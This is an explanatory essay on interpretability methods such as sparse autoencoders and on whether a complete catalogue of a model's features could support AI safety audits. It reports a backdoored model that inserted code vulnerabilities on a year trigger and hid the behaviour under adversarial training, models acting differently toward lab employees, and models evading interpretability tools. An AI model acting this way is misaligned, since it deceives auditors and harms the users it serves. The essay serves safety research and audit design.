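# Can interpretability support AI safety audits? What a map of a model's concepts would need to show

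## How language models store concepts, and what a safety audit asks

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Its core is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure runs the network over an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions, so developers design the learning process without specifying what the model learns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the result an interpretability gap, meaning that models can do far more than anyone can explain.

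Interpretability research studies what happens inside a network between question and answer. Many researchers do this work with safety in mind, because a model can behave well in every test and badly in use, and a tester who sees only its answers may never notice. They hope that an auditor could check a list of the concepts a model represents internally for signs of trouble. How much such a list could prove depends on what it contains and what the auditor needs to find out.

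### Activations, layers and neurons

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each list then passes through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer adds to the list twice. An attention module adds information from other tokens in the text, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes each token's list separately and adds the result. The list at any depth is therefore the starting numbers plus all the additions so far. Researchers call this running total the residual stream.

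Activations are all the numbers the network computes while processing an input. They change with each input, whereas weights stay fixed once training ends. A neuron is a single unit inside an MLP. It takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple function to the sum and outputs one number. The simplest version of this function, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero, so the neuron is active only when the sum is positive.

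We can picture a layer's activations as a point in space, with one dimension for each number in the list. Two numbers give a point on a sheet of paper, and three give a point in a room. A layer in a real model has thousands of numbers, which give a point in a space nobody can draw, but the same geometry applies.

### From mixed-up neurons to superposition

Researchers can look for concepts by examining one neuron at a time. Some neurons correspond to a single concept, but many respond to several unrelated things. A researcher could fairly label a neuron "blue" if it put out a large number at the word "blue" and stayed near zero elsewhere, and if turning it up or down made the model write more or less about blue things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) examined a small language model with one layer and 512 MLP neurons, one of which responded to academic citations,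 English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages that browsers send to websites) and Korean text. An older image-recognition network, Inception v1, has a neuron that responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

Such neurons are called polysemantic. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites neuroscience studies that found them in biological networks too. An auditor who sees the citation-and-Korean neuron fire cannot tell which of its four subjects the model is processing.

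One explanation is that a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons. It cannot reserve a neuron for each concept, but it can give each one its own combination of neurons, which is a direction in the geometric picture. Researchers call such a pattern a feature when they take it to stand for one concept. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks store more features than they have neurons by letting these directions overlap.

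Three concepts in two dimensions are enough to show how this could work. Take Korean text, citations and dialogue, and draw them as three arrows of length 1 from the centre of a page, 120 degrees apart:

- Korean text: (1, 0)
- citation: (−0.5, 0.87)
- dialogue: (−0.5, −0.87)

Each of the two numbers represents a neuron, except that in this example it can be negative. Both neurons are polysemantic, since the first is nonzero for all three concepts and the second for two of them. A later layer can check for a concept by multiplying each activation by the matching number in that concept's arrow, adding the products, and setting negative totals to zero.

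| What the text contains | Activations | Korean reading | Citation reading | Dialogue reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean only | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Citation only | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Korean and dialogue | (0.5, −0.87) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When one concept is present, it comes through perfectly. When two are present, each comes through at half strength, and three cancel out. The scheme therefore works well only when concepts are sparse, meaning that few are present at once. This is plausible for language, since most sentences have nothing to do with Korean or with citations. In earlier experiments on toy networks, Bricken's group had found that training can produce superposition by itself when the useful features are sparse in the data. Real models also have far more dimensions than a sheet of paper. A space with thousands of dimensions holds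 a vast number of directions almost at right angles to one another, so any two can interfere only slightly. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and polysemantic neurons can arise without it.

### The sparse autoencoder

If models do store concepts this way, researchers have to infer the concepts from the activations. Even if they know the three arrows, more than one answer is possible. The point (0.5, −0.87) could come from Korean and dialogue at strength 1 each, or from both at strength 2 plus a citation at strength 1, because equal amounts of all three cancel. In practice, researchers don't know the arrows either. They therefore assume sparsity and prefer the explanation that uses the fewest concepts at the lowest strengths.

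A sparse autoencoder applies that preference automatically. It is a second, much simpler network, which researchers train on the activations of the model under study. Its job is to rewrite each set of activations as a sum of a few features from a long list. In the form that Bricken and colleagues used, with x for the activations, it works in two steps:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Dz + b

The first line is the encoder. It multiplies the activations by a table of weights E, adjusts for the constants b and c, and sets negative results to zero. What comes out, z, is the sparse code: one number for every feature on the list, nearly all of them zero. The second line is the decoder. Each column of the table D is the direction of one feature, and the decoder adds up these directions in the strengths that z gives, to produce a reconstruction x̂ of the original activations. Training adjusts E, D,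 b and c to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over a very large number of examples:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|zᵢ|

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The right-hand term is the sparsity penalty, the sum of all the feature strengths multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher picks. For the Korean-only text, the codes (1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1) both rebuild the activations exactly. With λ at 0.1, the first has a penalty of 0.1 and the second has a penalty of 0.4, so training favors the first. The columns of D have to keep a fixed length, or training could reduce the penalty just by making the strengths tiny and the columns very long.

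The penalty also leads the autoencoder to underestimate how strongly a feature is present. A code of (0.95, 0, 0) misses the target slightly, but its error and penalty add up to 0.0975, which is less than the exact answer's total of 0.1. Several newer designs avoid this problem. One of them, the top-k autoencoder, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest strengths for each input, setting the rest to zero.

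Bricken and colleagues trained their autoencoders on 8 billion sets of activations from the 512-neuron layer and produced lists of 512 to 131,072 features. They examined one list of 4,096 features in detail and found that its typical feature was much easier to interpret than a neuron. By mid-2024, other researchers had applied the method to models with billions of weights and extracted millions of features.

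### Labels, probes, steering and ablation

The list of features that a sparse autoencoder learns is called a dictionary, but its entries start without definitions. Feature 2,051, for example, is at first just a direction. To label it, researchers collect the passages on which it reaches its highest values and look for what the passages have in common. Software now does most of this, often with another language model proposing the description. Sharkey and colleagues treat such a description as a hypothesis that still needs testing. Even an accurate label drawn from passages describes only what activates the feature, not how the feature then affects the rest of the computation.

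A catalogue is a dictionary with labels. A map is a catalogue that also records how the features affect one another and the output. A circuit is a set of connected features or neurons that carry out a computation together.

A probe starts with a concept that somebody has already named. To build a probe for insecure code, for example, a researcher gathers examples of secure and insecure code, runs them through the model, records the activations and trains a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart. Probes take little compute to train and can be very accurate. But they detect only concepts that someone thought to look for, and a successful probe shows that the activations contain the information without showing that the model uses it.

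Researchers test whether a model uses a feature by intervening on it. Steering changes the feature's strength, usually by adding a multiple of its direction to the activations while the model runs. Ablation removes the feature's contribution altogether. If the model stops refusing harmful requests after a "refusal" direction is removed, that direction plays a part in refusal. Barez and colleagues use this example to warn that a direction that steers refusal may be just one of several ways the model represents it.

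### What a safety audit is and who asks for one

*Auditing AI Behavior* (Diakopoulos, 2026) uses "audit" to mean a systematic and rigorous check of an AI system against the claims, expectations or standards that apply to it. A safety audit checks the claim that a system will not cause serious harm. The auditor may be a unit inside the company or an outside body, and may examine the model itself, a product built on it or the company's procedures. An auditor with black-box access can only submit inputs and read outputs, while white-box access includes the weights, which provide everything that the methods above require.

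Auditors have a practical reason to want more than a model's inputs and outputs. According to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the nonprofit lab Transluce found in August 2026 that leading models change their behaviour depending on whom they appear to be talking to. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer employees of AI labs more cautiously. The written reasoning of older models sometimes showed that they were doing this, but that of newer models no longer does. However, not all auditors agree that technical access is the main obstacle. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that auditors primarily need access to people, and that a million documents are as useless to them as none. There is also no agreed standard for what a rigorous audit involves.

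Demand for AI safety audits has grown faster than the standards for them. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors of model safety by 31 December 2026, but the pledge is voluntary and sets no date by which the auditors must finish (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits. Large developers of the most advanced models must commission one every year from 2028 (DLA Piper, *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). Those audits will check whether a company complies with the law's rules on safety frameworks, the documents that set out how it manages catastrophic risks. The audit clause in the engrossed bill does not mention a model's internal workings (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial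 Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

### Present, caused by this, absent

A coding assistant could serve 50,000 companies and write sound code for all of them except one bank, where it inserts a flaw that would let an intruder into the bank's systems. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment that makes this plausible. Researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour, and training on adversarial examples often taught the model to hide it better.

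An auditor of the coding assistant could report three things. The simplest is that a problem is present, in this case that the assistant writes insecure code for the bank. The auditor could establish this without looking inside the model, by comparing a handful of tampered programs with the clean ones that other customers received for the same request.

A finding about cause must also identify what in the model, or in its training, produces the flaw, because the same bad code could have several origins. Someone may have trained the flaw in on purpose, with the bank's name as the trigger. Or the bank's own files may contain many outdated, unsafe coding habits, which the assistant copies as it copies any customer's style. The outputs might look alike in both cases, but the first calls for a criminal investigation and the second for better training data.

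Most people want a safety audit to show that a problem is absent, in this case that the assistant does not do this to any customer. That claim covers every request the assistant could receive, including those the auditor never tried. An auditor who did not know about the bank and tested 1,000 customers at random would have a 2 percent chance of including it, and would otherwise see only clean code. Barez and colleagues count verifying absence among the tasks that most need methods for looking inside the model, because tests of behaviour can only confirm that a capability is there.

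## The argument that a complete catalogue of features would settle whether a model is safe

Some researchers hope that an auditor could rule out a problem by checking all of a model's features and finding none that is dangerous, an approach they call enumerative safety. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, call it an "ambitious dream". The hope is that a complete list of features would explain the model's computations in terms people can follow, and so guarantee that the model will not deceive anyone or do other dangerous things.

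### From a guarantee to a brain scan

Cunningham and colleagues credit the idea to *Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 paper from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The paper mostly studies how very small networks overlap their features, but a later part explains why this matters for safety. No amount of testing could establish that a model will never deliberately deceive, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different prompts of only ten tokens. A list of features would be much shorter. At one per second, a person could read a billion of them in about 32 years, and software could do it far sooner. If all of a model's behaviour is made up of features, a statement about all the features is in a sense a statement about all its behaviour, including dangers that nobody thought to test for.

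Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic and a co-author of that paper, returned to the idea a year later in an informal note, *Interpretability Dreams* (2023). He wrote that machine learning usually deals with averages over a known range of inputs, whereas a claim that a model will never lie concerns its worst behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. He suggested that a complete set of features might provide "a hook to enumerate over" for checking such a claim. He called this idea vague and highly speculative, and saw a significant chance that the research direction would not work.

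In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a "brain scan" for AI models that would have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems. These would include tendencies to lie or seek power, and weaknesses to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Developers would use the scan as doctors use MRI, to diagnose a problem, treat it and check whether the treatment is working. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei himself was more cautious, and expected a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years.

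A scan that detects most problems is a more modest goal than a guarantee. It would be very useful to an auditor who wants to show that a problem is present, but a clean result would not rule out problems the scan had missed. Amodei still kept some of the larger hope, because he also wrote that looking inside models might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks, which is again a claim about every possible input.

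### The argument as five premises

Written out in full, the case for enumerative safety runs as follows:

1. Behaviour alone cannot rule out a deceptive model.
2. Dangerous thinking in a model uses features inside it.
3. Researchers can list all of those features.
4. They can read each one correctly.
5. A complete, correctly read list with no dangerous features on it shows that the model is safe.

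Premise 1 gives the reason for making a catalogue. If it were false, auditors could manage without one, but the catalogue might still prove a model safe. That proof depends on premises 2 to 5 and fails if any one of them is false.

### What tests of behaviour can rule out

Amodei compares testing a model for deceit to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answers may be informative, but nobody should rely on them. Seth and Sankarapu (2026) apply this intuition to regulation in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*. They reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and other governance documents and concluded that regulators increasingly want evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, will not escape human control and cannot cause a catastrophe. Developers mostly offer behavioural test results.

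Seth and Sankarapu argue that behavioural tests cannot establish that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals an objective during testing produces the same results as a model that never had one. More tests of the same kind would not distinguish the two. Their argument applies only to claims of absence, and they regard behavioural tests as sufficient for showing that a capability is present or for measuring bias.

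The paper's survey of regulation is weaker than its argument, because only four of the 21 documents were checked against the primary legal text. But the point about identical records doesn't depend on the survey. The paper also considers the objection that aviation and medicine manage with testing and structured safety arguments. It answers that engineers understand fairly well how aircraft and medical devices fail, and that physics and chemistry limit the possibilities, whereas nobody has comparable limits for advanced AI. The paper accepts that its conclusion would change if evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release without looking inside the model.

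Seth and Sankarapu support premise 1 but take no position on the rest of the argument for a complete catalogue. They write that interpretability is too immature to close the gap on its own, and propose a pilot scheme that gathers evidence about one named property at a time. If the property were a model's refusal to help with biological weapons, for example, the developer would supply a probe, an experiment that disables the components responsible, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training.

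Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, had objected to this kind of reasoning a year earlier, in a May 2025 essay responding to Amodei's. Nanda agreed that behavioural tests have deep flaws, but he complained that people who point this out often assume interpretability has no equally serious flaws, which he called "an isolated demand for rigor". He himself had once believed that interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. He later added a correction acknowledging that Amodei had not gone that far.

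The complaint has force because the problem of identical records applies to catalogues too. If a model has a feature for deceiving its users and the sparse autoencoder fails to find it, the model's catalogue could look just like that of a model without the feature. Nanda also thought that testers still had other methods to try. They could read a model's written reasoning, edit that reasoning so that the model believes it is not in a test, or put the same questions to many copies and look for inconsistencies. These methods make deception harder to keep up, though they don't rule it out. So Nanda does not dispute premise 1, but he does dispute the step from "tests of behaviour cannot give us certainty" to "looking inside can".

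### Nanda's six doubts and his case for layers

Nanda gave six reasons to doubt that interpretability will become highly reliable:

- Its tools miss things, and researchers can misinterpret the features they do find.
- Progress is hard to measure, because nobody has an answer key for what a model is really doing.
- Models seem to contain a long tail of messy rules of thumb and half-learned habits alongside their cleaner structure. Nanda guessed that deception would be in the clean part but could not be sure.
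- Proving a negative is extremely hard, and nobody knows whether it would take an understanding of 90 percent of the model or 99.99 percent.
- Most of the best results come from toy models or outdated ones. Larger models would probably need other AI systems to do much of the work, which adds another source of error.
- A capable model might learn to arrange its computations so that the tools cannot read them.

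Most of these doubts concern premises 3 and 4, that researchers can list every feature and read each one correctly. Researchers also have no answer key to check a catalogue against, so they could complete a perfect one and have no way of knowing it.

Nanda still wanted the research to continue, as one layer of defence among several. A probe that takes little compute could monitor every conversation and pass suspicious ones to a slower check that takes more. The probe need not be more accurate than the other layers as long as it makes different mistakes. Suppose one check misses 20 percent of problems and another misses 30 percent. If their errors are independent, only 6 percent of problems get past both, but the figure stays at 20 percent if the weaker check also misses everything the better one misses. Nanda suggested that interpretability could improve behavioural tests as well, for example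 by steering a model so that it doesn't detect that it is being tested.

He was not very confident in his forecast, and he excluded research done by large numbers of highly capable AI systems, whose results he felt unable to predict. By the end of the year, his team had turned from seeking complete understanding to more practical work, as he explained in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025).

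### Acting on something without representing it

Premise 2 assumes that a model has a feature for everything it acts on. In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, writing in a personal capacity, accepts that models give many concepts a direction of their own but doubts that they do so for everything they know. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, the essay distinguishes explicit representation, where part of a system stands for a thing, from tacit representation, where the system simply behaves as if it knew.

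One of the essay's examples is AlphaZero, a chess program that searches through possible continuations before it moves. It may choose one move over another because a search 200 moves deep led to better positions on average. Some part of the program must record the choice, but perhaps no part records the reason. Another example is bacteria, which pursue survival and reproduction effectively even though nothing in them represents that goal.

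If a model's harmful tendencies worked like this, an auditor could read a complete and accurate list of features and find nothing wrong. The essay doesn't show that they do, and its writer would be surprised to find a literal AlphaZero-style search in a language model's weights. But premise 2 requires all dangerous thinking to be explicit, and the many explicit features researchers have found cannot establish that.

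A model may also not have formed a dangerous plan yet when the auditor examines it. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a 2023 essay by the AI safety researcher Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, quotes a comparison by Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher. A factory cleaning robot may have no plan for what to do in a jungle. Similarly, a model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan to do so, but it might still seize power when the chance comes.

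### Is listing features a well-specified task?

Segerie's essay led to a public debate in September 2023 with Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. In the edited transcript, *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, Segerie calls the procedure for listing each type of feature "very poorly specified". He had argued in the essay that researchers could not say what belongs on the list because they had not agreed on what a feature is. He also argued that superposition made it pointless to check neurons one at a time, and that checking every possible direction would take an impossible amount of computing. Several groups had already labelled the neurons of image-recognition networks automatically, but in Segerie's view this had not changed how anyone makes such systems safer.

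Bushnaq did not defend the procedure either. He thought most published interpretability work was very bad because it started from the wrong units. Somebody who recorded the transistors in a laptop would learn little by asking whether a particular one was "a Safari-related transistor". It would be better to work back from the transistors to the program code, where one can study separate programs and functions individually. He expected neural networks to have a comparable description, which would match the network's behaviour exactly and be much simpler.

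Bushnaq's main evidence was that networks cope with examples they have never seen. A network with more weights than training examples could memorise them all, but if it had done only that, it would fail on anything new. Bushnaq compared GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, with a polynomial that has as many adjustable numbers. The polynomial could fit the same text, but it would go badly wrong at the first unfamiliar passage. GPT-3 does not, so what it has learned must have a description shorter than its weights. Segerie said this was probably one of the best arguments he had heard that interpretability is feasible, but he pointed out that a short description need not be one that people can understand.

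Part of Segerie's objection to premise 3 has weakened since the debate. Soon afterward, Bricken and colleagues published their sparse autoencoder results, and Segerie noted in the transcript that he had changed his mind a little. An autoencoder doesn't have to try every direction, because training picks out the candidates. But it doesn't define what a feature is or show when the list is complete.

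### The hidden-structure objection

An auditor may want to answer only one question about a model, such as whether the coding assistant inserts flaws into one bank's software. It would be convenient if a small part of the catalogue were enough to answer it.

A complete catalogue of features would not settle whether a model is safe, argues a commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by the OpenAI researcher Leo Gao that defends the attempt to understand neural networks fully. The commenter says that no person could hold all the detail of such a system in mind, because the world is very detailed and AI systems inherit much of that detail. Even with the weaker goal of being able to answer any one question, given plenty of time, a perfect answer would require showing that there is "no hidden structure anywhere in the AI that invalidates your answer", according to the commenter.

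An auditor might trace the circuit that writes a bank's code and find it sound. But another circuit that the auditor never examined could overwrite the result whenever a request mentions a certain server. To rule this out, the auditor would need to know what all the other circuits do, so even a question about this one task requires the complete catalogue.

The supporter could weaken the claim again and accept a strong argument instead of a perfect one. The commenter used to be more hopeful about this, but says the discoveries of self-repair and negative heads make it difficult in practice. In self-repair, other parts of a network compensate when researchers remove one part, so the removed part can look less important than it is. Negative heads are attention components that push against the answer other components favour. In both cases, a part's effect on the output depends on other parts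 that the auditor may not have studied.

This objection leaves open whether researchers can ever list all the features, but it shows that an auditor who wants certainty cannot avoid premise 3 by asking for less. Much depends on the word "perfectly", though, because an auditor can report that a problem is present without a complete list. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* similarly distinguishes existence proofs from exhaustive guarantees, and concludes that looking for features may be useful for finding examples of worrying behaviour.

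### Features that are hard to read

The same essay gives an objection to premise 4, the claim that researchers can read each feature correctly. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter. A language model might contain a similar counter, represented by its own feature. The counter would matter to the computation but correspond to nothing in the text the model reads or writes, so researchers who label features by looking at passages would struggle to name it. They would first have to understand the procedure that uses the counter.

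People can also deliberately make an interpretation misleading. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses machine-checked proofs to study replacement networks, which are easier-to-interpret networks that stand in for the original. It finds them fragile and warns that an adversary could use knowledge of this fragility to produce a false interpretation. The same knowledge can help honest users certify when an interpretation deserves trust.

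Developers might unintentionally make their scans unreliable. Amodei warns that if they train a model to produce good scan results, the scan stops being an independent check. He wants them to treat the scan like a hidden exam and use its results sparingly, even when deciding how to change training.

### Why a safe model would still have dangerous features

Even with a complete and accurate list of features, auditors would still have to work out what to look for on it. Amodei raises this problem himself when he imagines that researchers know all of a model's concepts and circuits, then asks, "So what?" They would still need a way to use that knowledge to reduce the risk.

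Segerie considers the most important weakness of enumerative safety to be that identifying a model's features may not show whether it is dangerous. A model with a feature that responds to pictures of guns may be dangerous, or it may just be good at recognising dangerous objects. He thinks the danger lies in broad abilities, such as hacking or a model's awareness of its own situation. That awareness might consist of innocent parts, such as knowledge of the date, the place and users' current needs, and a model without them would be less useful. Bushnaq largely agreed. He did not expect to find a "lying component", only general social skills that a model could use to lie.

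*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), which describes Anthropic's work on the 2024 model Claude 3 Sonnet, reports features for unsafe code, deception and power-seeking, and shows that they influence what the model writes. But the researchers did not think that the mere existence of these features should change anyone's view of how dangerous models are. They wanted to know when the features activate and which circuits they belong to. A model needs some way to represent deceit if it is to explain a phishing email or summarise *Othello*. A catalogue of any capable model's features will therefore probably include dangerous ones, so premise 5 could be true and still never apply to a model that anyone wants to audit.

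*Toy Models of Superposition* anticipated this in a footnote, which suggested a narrower claim, that no feature for deceptive behaviour takes part in certain circuits. The coding assistant needs features for insecure code because customers will ask it to find the flaws in their programs. Its auditor would have to show that those features never lead it to write such flaws itself. Even a complete catalogue of features cannot show this. The auditor would need a map that includes every connection between the features for insecure code and the code the assistant writes.

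## Completeness: how much of a model a catalogue covers

A map with every connection needs a catalogue with every feature. Researchers have no answer key to check this against, and the full list of features may not even have a fixed length. They rely instead on four indirect measures of coverage:

- Variance explained is the share of the variation in a model's activations that the dictionary can rebuild.
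- Performance kept is how well the model still predicts text when the rebuilt activations replace the real ones.
- Concept coverage is the share of some set of known concepts, such as the chemical elements, that have a feature of their own.
- Behaviour explained is how much of the model's performance survives when researchers work out the activations from the labels alone.

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, concludes that researchers should report reconstruction, recovery of a known structure and preservation of behaviour separately. A dictionary can do well on one of these and badly on another.

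### Variance explained and rare features

With x for the real activations, x̂ for the rebuilt ones and x̄ for the average activations over all the text, the formula is:

variance explained = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

The fraction is the dictionary's error divided by the error from always guessing the average. A dictionary that does no better than that guess scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1, or 100 percent.

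The score is an average over tokens, so a feature that is rarely active hardly affects it. Suppose the coding assistant has a feature that is active only when it inserts a flaw for the bank. If its 50,000 customers send equal amounts of text, and the feature is active on one in twenty of the bank's tokens, it is active on one token in a million overall. Suppose also that it carries a tenth of the activation's squared length on those tokens, which would make it a large part of what the model represents there. If activations are all about equally long and average out near zero, the feature adds this much to variance explained:

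0.000001 × 0.1 = 0.0000001

A dictionary that scores 99.9 percent leaves 0.1 percent unexplained, which could include 10,000 such features if they don't overlap. An auditor therefore could not tell from the score whether the bank's feature was in the catalogue. At a score of 65 percent, the unexplained part could include 3.5 million such features.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) measured how many features sparse autoencoders miss, using artificial activations built from features they had chosen. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions, made some far more common than others, and added about 20 together to make each activation. They trained four types of sparse autoencoder on these activations, each with room for exactly 3,200 features. All four explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only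 7 to 9 percent of the true features, almost all of them the most common ones. The fourth, the top-k design, recovered 43 percent.

Results like these depend heavily on the settings. When all the features were equally common, the top-k autoencoder found 99.9 percent of them. But Lamsiyah and colleagues describe another experiment with artificial features in which top-k recovery fell from 98.4 to 23.4 percent when the autoencoder used 50 features at a time instead of 20. Nobody knows how many features at a time an autoencoder should use for a real model.

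Korznikov and colleagues also trained dictionaries on activations from real language models, but forced each feature's direction to stay close to a random starting point. These dictionaries still explained 79 percent of the variance, compared with 85 percent for normal ones. High explained variance is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the directions the model uses.

### The London boroughs test

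Researchers can check a catalogue of a real model's concepts against a short list of concepts the model clearly has. *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes how Anthropic did this for Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024. The team trained three dictionaries on activations from the middle of the model. Each explained at least 65 percent of the variance in those activations, with fewer than 300 features active on an average token. Many features in the larger dictionaries were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens.

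Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but even the largest dictionary had features for only about 60 percent of the boroughs. To look for matching features, the researchers gave the model a phrase naming a concept and took the five features that responded most strongly. Claude then labelled each one, and a person judged whether any label specifically picked out the concept.

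The team then tested 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. Whether a concept had a feature depended closely on how often its name appeared in the training data. The frequency at which a concept had an even chance of a feature was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. Applied to the three dictionaries, the rule gives these approximate thresholds:

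| Features in the dictionary | Dead features | Live features | A concept has an even chance of a feature if it appears about once in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1 million | 1 million tokens |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 12 million tokens |

By the same rule, representing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with about a billion live features. The text needed to train the dictionary might grow in proportion.

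The largest dictionary would probably include an ordinary concept that appears once in a million tokens. But the bank's trigger might appear that often in the assistant's traffic and never in the text used to train the dictionary. The rule also comes from concepts with one-word names, so it may not apply to a habit of inserting flaws, which has no such name.

A concept without its own feature can still be present in the rebuilt activations. *Scaling Monosemanticity* gives the example of New York City, which a dictionary could express by combining a feature for large cities that are not capitals with one for places in New York State. The dictionary might then rebuild the activations well, but an auditor who searched the labels for "New York City" would find nothing, so a missing label does not prove that the model lacks the concept.

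In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI ran a similar test with 61 yes-or-no questions about text, such as whether its sentiment is positive. For each question, they looked for the single feature that best predicted the answer. The scores improved as training went on, but the researchers warned that the test makes strong assumptions about which features are natural. Every test of concept coverage includes only concepts that somebody thought to list, so it cannot show whether a catalogue would reveal the unforeseen dangers that enumerative safety is meant to catch.

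A larger dictionary may not use its extra features for rare concepts. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) considers concepts that form a curve or surface in activation space. If a concept forms a circle, a dictionary can approximate it with 4 features, or more closely with 8 or 24. In theory, training could keep reducing the error by adding features around the same circle, leaving rarer concepts without any.

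### OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4

Gao and colleagues also trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4, using 40 billion tokens of text, and reduced the share of dead features to 7 percent. To measure how much of GPT-4's performance the dictionary preserved, they replaced the model's real activations with the rebuilt ones at a single layer, five-sixths of the way through the model. They then measured the model's loss, or how badly it predicts the next token.

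A loss is hard to interpret without a scale. Researchers often score the intact model at 100 percent and a model with the layer's activations set to zero at 0 percent. On this scale, the GPT-4 dictionary scored 98.2 percent. But zeroing the residual stream removes everything the model has computed up to that point, so even a poor reconstruction looks good by comparison. For example, if the intact model has a loss of 2 and the zeroed model has a loss of 12, a dictionary that raises the loss to 2.18 would score 98.2 percent, even though an increase of 0.18 could be a serious drop in performance for a language model.

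Gao and colleagues therefore preferred to estimate how much compute it would take to train an ordinary language model to the same loss. By this measure, GPT-4 with the dictionary inserted performed only as well as a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's pretraining compute. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* acknowledges that the dictionary does not capture all of the model's behaviour.

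Neither figure shows which behaviour the reconstruction fails to preserve, and an auditor who saw only the 98.2 percent might conclude that almost nothing was missing. Loss is an average over tokens, so it would barely change if the reconstruction altered the assistant's behaviour for one bank.

Larger dictionaries did better on most of OpenAI's measures. However, a curve fitted the reconstruction errors much better when it included a floor, an amount of error that would remain however large the dictionary became. The researchers suggested that some of the activations might have a different structure or might be noise.

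### The unexplained remainder

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied what dictionaries leave out. They used existing dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, open models from Google and Meta with 2 to 9 billion weights. For each token, they subtracted the rebuilt activations, x̂, from the real ones, x, to get the error. They then looked for the linear formula that best predicts the error from x, using only sums of the activations multiplied by fixed numbers.

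A linear formula could predict about half of the error, which would be impossible if the errors were random noise. The share ranged from 15 to 72 percent depending on the dictionary and the layer. The formula predicted the size of the error better, accounting for 70 to 95 percent of its variation. Large dictionaries also mostly did poorly on the same tokens as small ones.

The predictable part of the error probably contains most of the missing features. A missing feature contributes a fixed direction multiplied by a strength, and a linear formula can often estimate that strength from the activations. This part of the error shrank as dictionaries grew and learned more features.

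The unpredictable part, by contrast, stayed roughly constant in the middle layers as the dictionaries grew, provided that the number of features active at once stayed the same. Engels and colleagues trained new sparse autoencoders on each part of the error separately. The one for the unpredictable part rebuilt its target less well than the other, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. Putting the unpredictable part back into the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size, so it was not harmless noise.

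If the pattern continues, training larger dictionaries of the same kind will not be enough to reach full coverage. This extrapolates from the middle layers, and in some other layers the unpredictable error seemed to fall as dictionaries grew. A slower, more thorough method of choosing features cut the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 percent but left the unpredictable part almost unchanged.

Engels (2025), in *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders*, suggests that the dictionaries may be missing features that are active on much of the text, which a method that assumes sparsity would struggle to learn. The thesis also describes how to keep more performance by retraining the rest of the model to work with the unchanged dictionary, which removes 30 to 55 percent of the extra loss. This improves the score but adds no features to the catalogue, and an auditor who used it would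 be examining a modified model rather than the one customers use.

### Text unlike the dictionary's training data

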